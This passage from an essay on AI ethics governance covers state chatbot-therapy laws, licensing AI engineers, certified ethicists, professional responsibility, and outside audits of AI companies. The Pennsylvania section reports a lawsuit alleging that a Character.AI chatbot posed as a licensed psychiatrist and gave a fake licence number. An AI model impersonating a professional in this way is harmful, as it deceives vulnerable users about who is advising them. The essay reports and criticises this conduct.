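- **Rhode Island and Vermont** passed laws in June 2026 that, like Illinois's, require a licensed professional to provide the therapy.

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) reports that the bans had spread to seven states by November 2026, including Colorado and Maine. The count includes Tennessee, so it depends on what one calls a ban. Moen also finds twelve laws in eleven states on "companion" chatbots, which people use for company or romance. Under these laws, providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI and refer those who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

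Illinois copied the rule about who may treat a client, while Utah copied part of the rule on confidentiality. Utah's approach seems better suited to general chatbots, though it does nothing to make their advice competent, because people will confide in them whether or not a company calls the product therapy.

Pennsylvania has relied on older law. In May 2026, after an investigation into the unlicensed practice of medicine, Governor Josh Shapiro's administration sued the chatbot company Character.AI, alleging that a chatbot posed as a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake Pennsylvania licence number. A person who did this would be breaking the law, and the state wants a court to stop the company's chatbots from doing the same. If the state wins, the case will be a good example of Mussgnug's point that a field's existing norms can apply to AI without anyone inventing new ones.

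### Four ways to share out the work

Therapists had boards, duties and confidentiality laws long before chatbots existed, but most software has no equivalent profession. Proposals for organising AI ethics differ mainly in who would be held responsible.

| Arrangement | Who has the duty | Main sanction | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licensed profession | AI engineers | Loss of the licence | Managers' decisions and unlicensed builders |
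| An occupation of AI ethicists | Specialist advisers | Usually none | Decisions on which nobody has to consult them |
| Existing professions | Doctors, lawyers and others who use AI | Discipline or a malpractice suit | Products that people use without a professional |
| Public regulation with outside review | Companies | Fines or a ban on the product | Harms that neither the law nor the reviewer looks for |

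### Licensing AI engineers

Suppose developers discover that their hiring tool discriminates against minorities, and that fixing this would make the tool perform worse. They tell their managers, who do not care and threaten to replace them. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai call this a social dilemma (*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, 2021). Society would be better off if every developer refused to continue, but a developer who refuses alone loses the job and changes nothing. Companies face a similar problem, since one that slows down for ethical reasons may lose to its competitors.

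Strümke and colleagues propose a binding professional code modelled on medicine's. If the whole profession refuses to do something, a company cannot replace the person who objects. They think this would free companies from their own dilemma too, because none of them could hire people for unethical work. They also support legislation, but expect it to come too late and leave gaps.

*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) also proposes licensing engineers. They would need standard training and proof of competence before they could build commercial AI products. They would write binding technical and ethical standards for each domain, and those who fell below a minimum standard of care could lose their livelihood. An engineer whose manager wanted to skip a test could then reply that skipping it would be malpractice.

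Sharma's leading example is the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19. Companies and researchers produced hundreds within months, and one team built and deployed its tool in four weeks. A review of 62 models found none fit for clinical use, often because their makers had made basic errors in training or testing them. A licensing exam for engineers could cover such errors. But hospitals also chose to use unproven tools, and licensing engineers would not have stopped them.

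The best precedent for Sharma comes from structural engineering. For many American building projects, a licensed engineer must approve and seal the plans. After two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri's licensing board revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for the design. Because the law required a named person to approve the work, the board knew whom to hold responsible.

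Doctors' refusal to take part in executions is a closer test of the social dilemma. The American Medical Association's ethics code forbids them to participate. In 2006 two anaesthetists withdrew from a planned execution in California, and the state had to postpone it. California has executed nobody since, though mainly for other reasons. Other states have continued to find doctors or other medical staff for executions, and some keep their names secret. Strümke and colleagues think it highly unlikely that another professional would do what the code forbids. That is too optimistic even for medicine, and a software company can recruit from many more countries than a prison can.

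The legal scholar Bryan Choi is sceptical of malpractice standards for AI engineers because the field is young and its members do not agree on good practice. Sharma replies that creating a profession would force the field to mature. The history of medicine gives this some support, since American states licensed doctors in the nineteenth century, before doctors could cure most diseases. But the ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 on grounds similar to Choi's, and the licensing exam that states later offered failed because too few people took it.

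A more serious objection is that individual engineers often do not make the decisions that matter. Mussgnug notes that responsible AI also requires an ethics for organisations. Anthropic's choice of the more usable version of Mythos 5, for example, did not require any engineer to break a technical standard. Sharma hopes to move control over design from companies to engineers. A licence would do this only if the law also forbade companies to release products without an engineer's approval.

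People also don't need to be engineers to build with AI. Mussgnug points to platforms for making AI applications without writing code. A teacher could use one to make a tool that grades essays, and it would be absurd to require an engineering licence for every such experiment. A narrower rule, modelled on the structural engineer's seal, would let anyone build a system but require a company to get a licensed engineer's approval before using it for certain purposes, such as choosing patients for treatment. This rule would not cover most of the dangerous decisions about general-purpose models, which have no single purpose to approve.

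A simpler proposal is an oath, such as the one the computer scientist Oren Etzioni drafted in 2018 for people who work on AI, modelled on the Hippocratic Oath. On its own, an oath is even easier to ignore than a code. The Netherlands has shown how to strengthen one without creating a licensed profession. Since 2015 bank employees there have had to swear to put customers' interests first, and a disciplinary body can fine them or bar them from banking for up to three years. Covering every employee avoids the problem of defining an engineer. However, a disciplinary body can more easily prove that a clerk looked up a neighbour's account than that an executive chose a harmful strategy.

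No American state requires AI engineers to have a licence. Sharma's proposal would need state legislatures, companies and engineers to accept for AI what they rejected for ordinary software.

### A separate occupation of AI ethicists

Specialist ethicists could supply the time and training that Strümke and colleagues say developers lack. An ethicist would join a project early, identify people it might harm and help the team choose between conflicting principles. A recognised qualification would let companies distinguish trained advisers from people who only have the job title.

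Hospitals have moved in this direction. Since 2018, American ethics consultants have been able to earn a national certificate, which requires an exam and hundreds of hours of experience. But these consultants know hospitals well. Mussgnug mocks the ethicist who advises on health care, finance and education without expertise in any of them, and argues that treating AI as new territory flatters such people. AI ethicists would be more useful if they were trained for particular fields.

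Europe's data protection officers are the best precedent for giving such advisers some security. Since 2018, EU law has required public bodies, and companies that monitor people or process sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint one. The officer reports to the highest level of management, and the company may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or punish them for doing it. The officer cannot veto a product, but a company that ignores the advice may have to explain itself to a regulator that can fine it.

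AI ethicists usually have neither this protection nor the backing of a regulator. The breakup of ethics teams at Google and Microsoft shows how little ethicists can do without either. A certificate would not have saved those teams, and it might even make ethics washing easier.

In 2026, people can still call themselves AI ethicists without any qualifications, and the EU's AI Act does not require companies to appoint one.

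### Responsibility within existing professions

Mussgnug's argument most naturally supports organising AI ethics within existing professions. Under this arrangement, a doctor remains responsible for a diagnosis and a lawyer for a brief, whatever tools they use, and their licensing boards and courts enforce that responsibility.

Handling AI ethics through existing professions can work quickly because they already have rules. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 under a rule on honest filings that was decades older than the chatbot. But lawyers have since made the same mistake in hundreds of cases, so the rule has been better at settling who is to blame than at preventing the error.

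A nurse often cannot check an AI system's warning the way the lawyers could have looked up the cases, and may have to use the system because the hospital bought it. Holding professionals responsible for a system they cannot control puts them in what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where they take the blame for the system's failures.

California's legislature tried to deal with this in 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) describes four bills that reached Governor Gavin Newsom. He signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement and applies medical confidentiality law to health care chatbots. He also signed SB 503, which requires developers and users of AI in health care to look for and reduce certain risks of bias. But he vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected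 clinicians who override an AI system from retaliation. He objected that the state's labour commissioner would have had to decide questions about clinical standards.

The governor also vetoed SB 903, a broader version of the Illinois act. An earlier draft of the bill had passed the state senate 39–0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), would have corrected two faults of the Illinois act. It included psychiatrists, and it allowed a chatbot to treat patients if the Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared it for that use and it complied with federal privacy law.

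SB 903 also divided responsibility between therapists and their employers. If an employer required a therapist to use a tool, the employer would have had to make sure it was lawful. The therapist would not have faced discipline for a violation caused solely by a feature the therapist could not control. Newsom objected to the breadth of the bill's restrictions, including the requirement that a professional approve routine screening decisions.

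Newsom was right that routine screening would have taken up the time of scarce therapists. But the two vetoes left a central gap in this arrangement. California's clinicians keep the right to disagree with an AI system, but have gained no new protection if their employer punishes them for it. The BART engineers were also right to exercise their judgement, and they lost their jobs for it.

Existing professions also cannot help people who use a product on their own. When someone talks to a chatbot instead of a therapist, there is no professional for a board to discipline, so only rules for the company can protect them.

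### Public regulation with outside review

A government can require companies to meet safety standards and let independent experts check whether they do. The organisation is then responsible no matter who within it made the decision, and the standards also apply to products built by unlicensed people.

Drug regulation is the strongest precedent. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly asked for more evidence of its safety and withheld approval despite pressure from the company. By the end of 1961, doctors elsewhere had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Because Kelsey had the power to keep thalidomide off the market until the company answered her questions, she did not need to know in advance what harm it would do. Google's ethics council, for example, never had that power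 over Google's products.

The main precedent against outside review is Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, an independent firm of qualified accountants that approved accounts hiding Enron's debts. In 2000 Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, which gave it a strong reason to keep Enron happy. Congress later barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect auditors. AI auditors will face the same temptation if the companies they review choose and pay them.

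American states have begun to adopt outside review for AI. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California joined Connecticut and Virginia in 2026 by creating a state-recognised system of AI audits and independent verification organisations. Another new California law, SB 1119, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and lets harmed children or their parents sue. The right to sue provides stronger accountability than an audit alone, because families can act even if the auditor and the state do not.

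The federal government is moving the other way. WilmerHale also reports that the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump in Washington in late September and endorsed a plan that favours self-regulation over government oversight. The defence contractors of the 1980s also policed themselves, but their main customer was the government, which could threaten to stop buying, whereas most AI companies have many other customers.

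Outside reviewers still need knowledge of the field where people will use a product. An AI auditor can measure how often a companion chatbot fails to detect that a child is talking about suicide, but deciding how the chatbot should respond requires someone who has worked with suicidal children.
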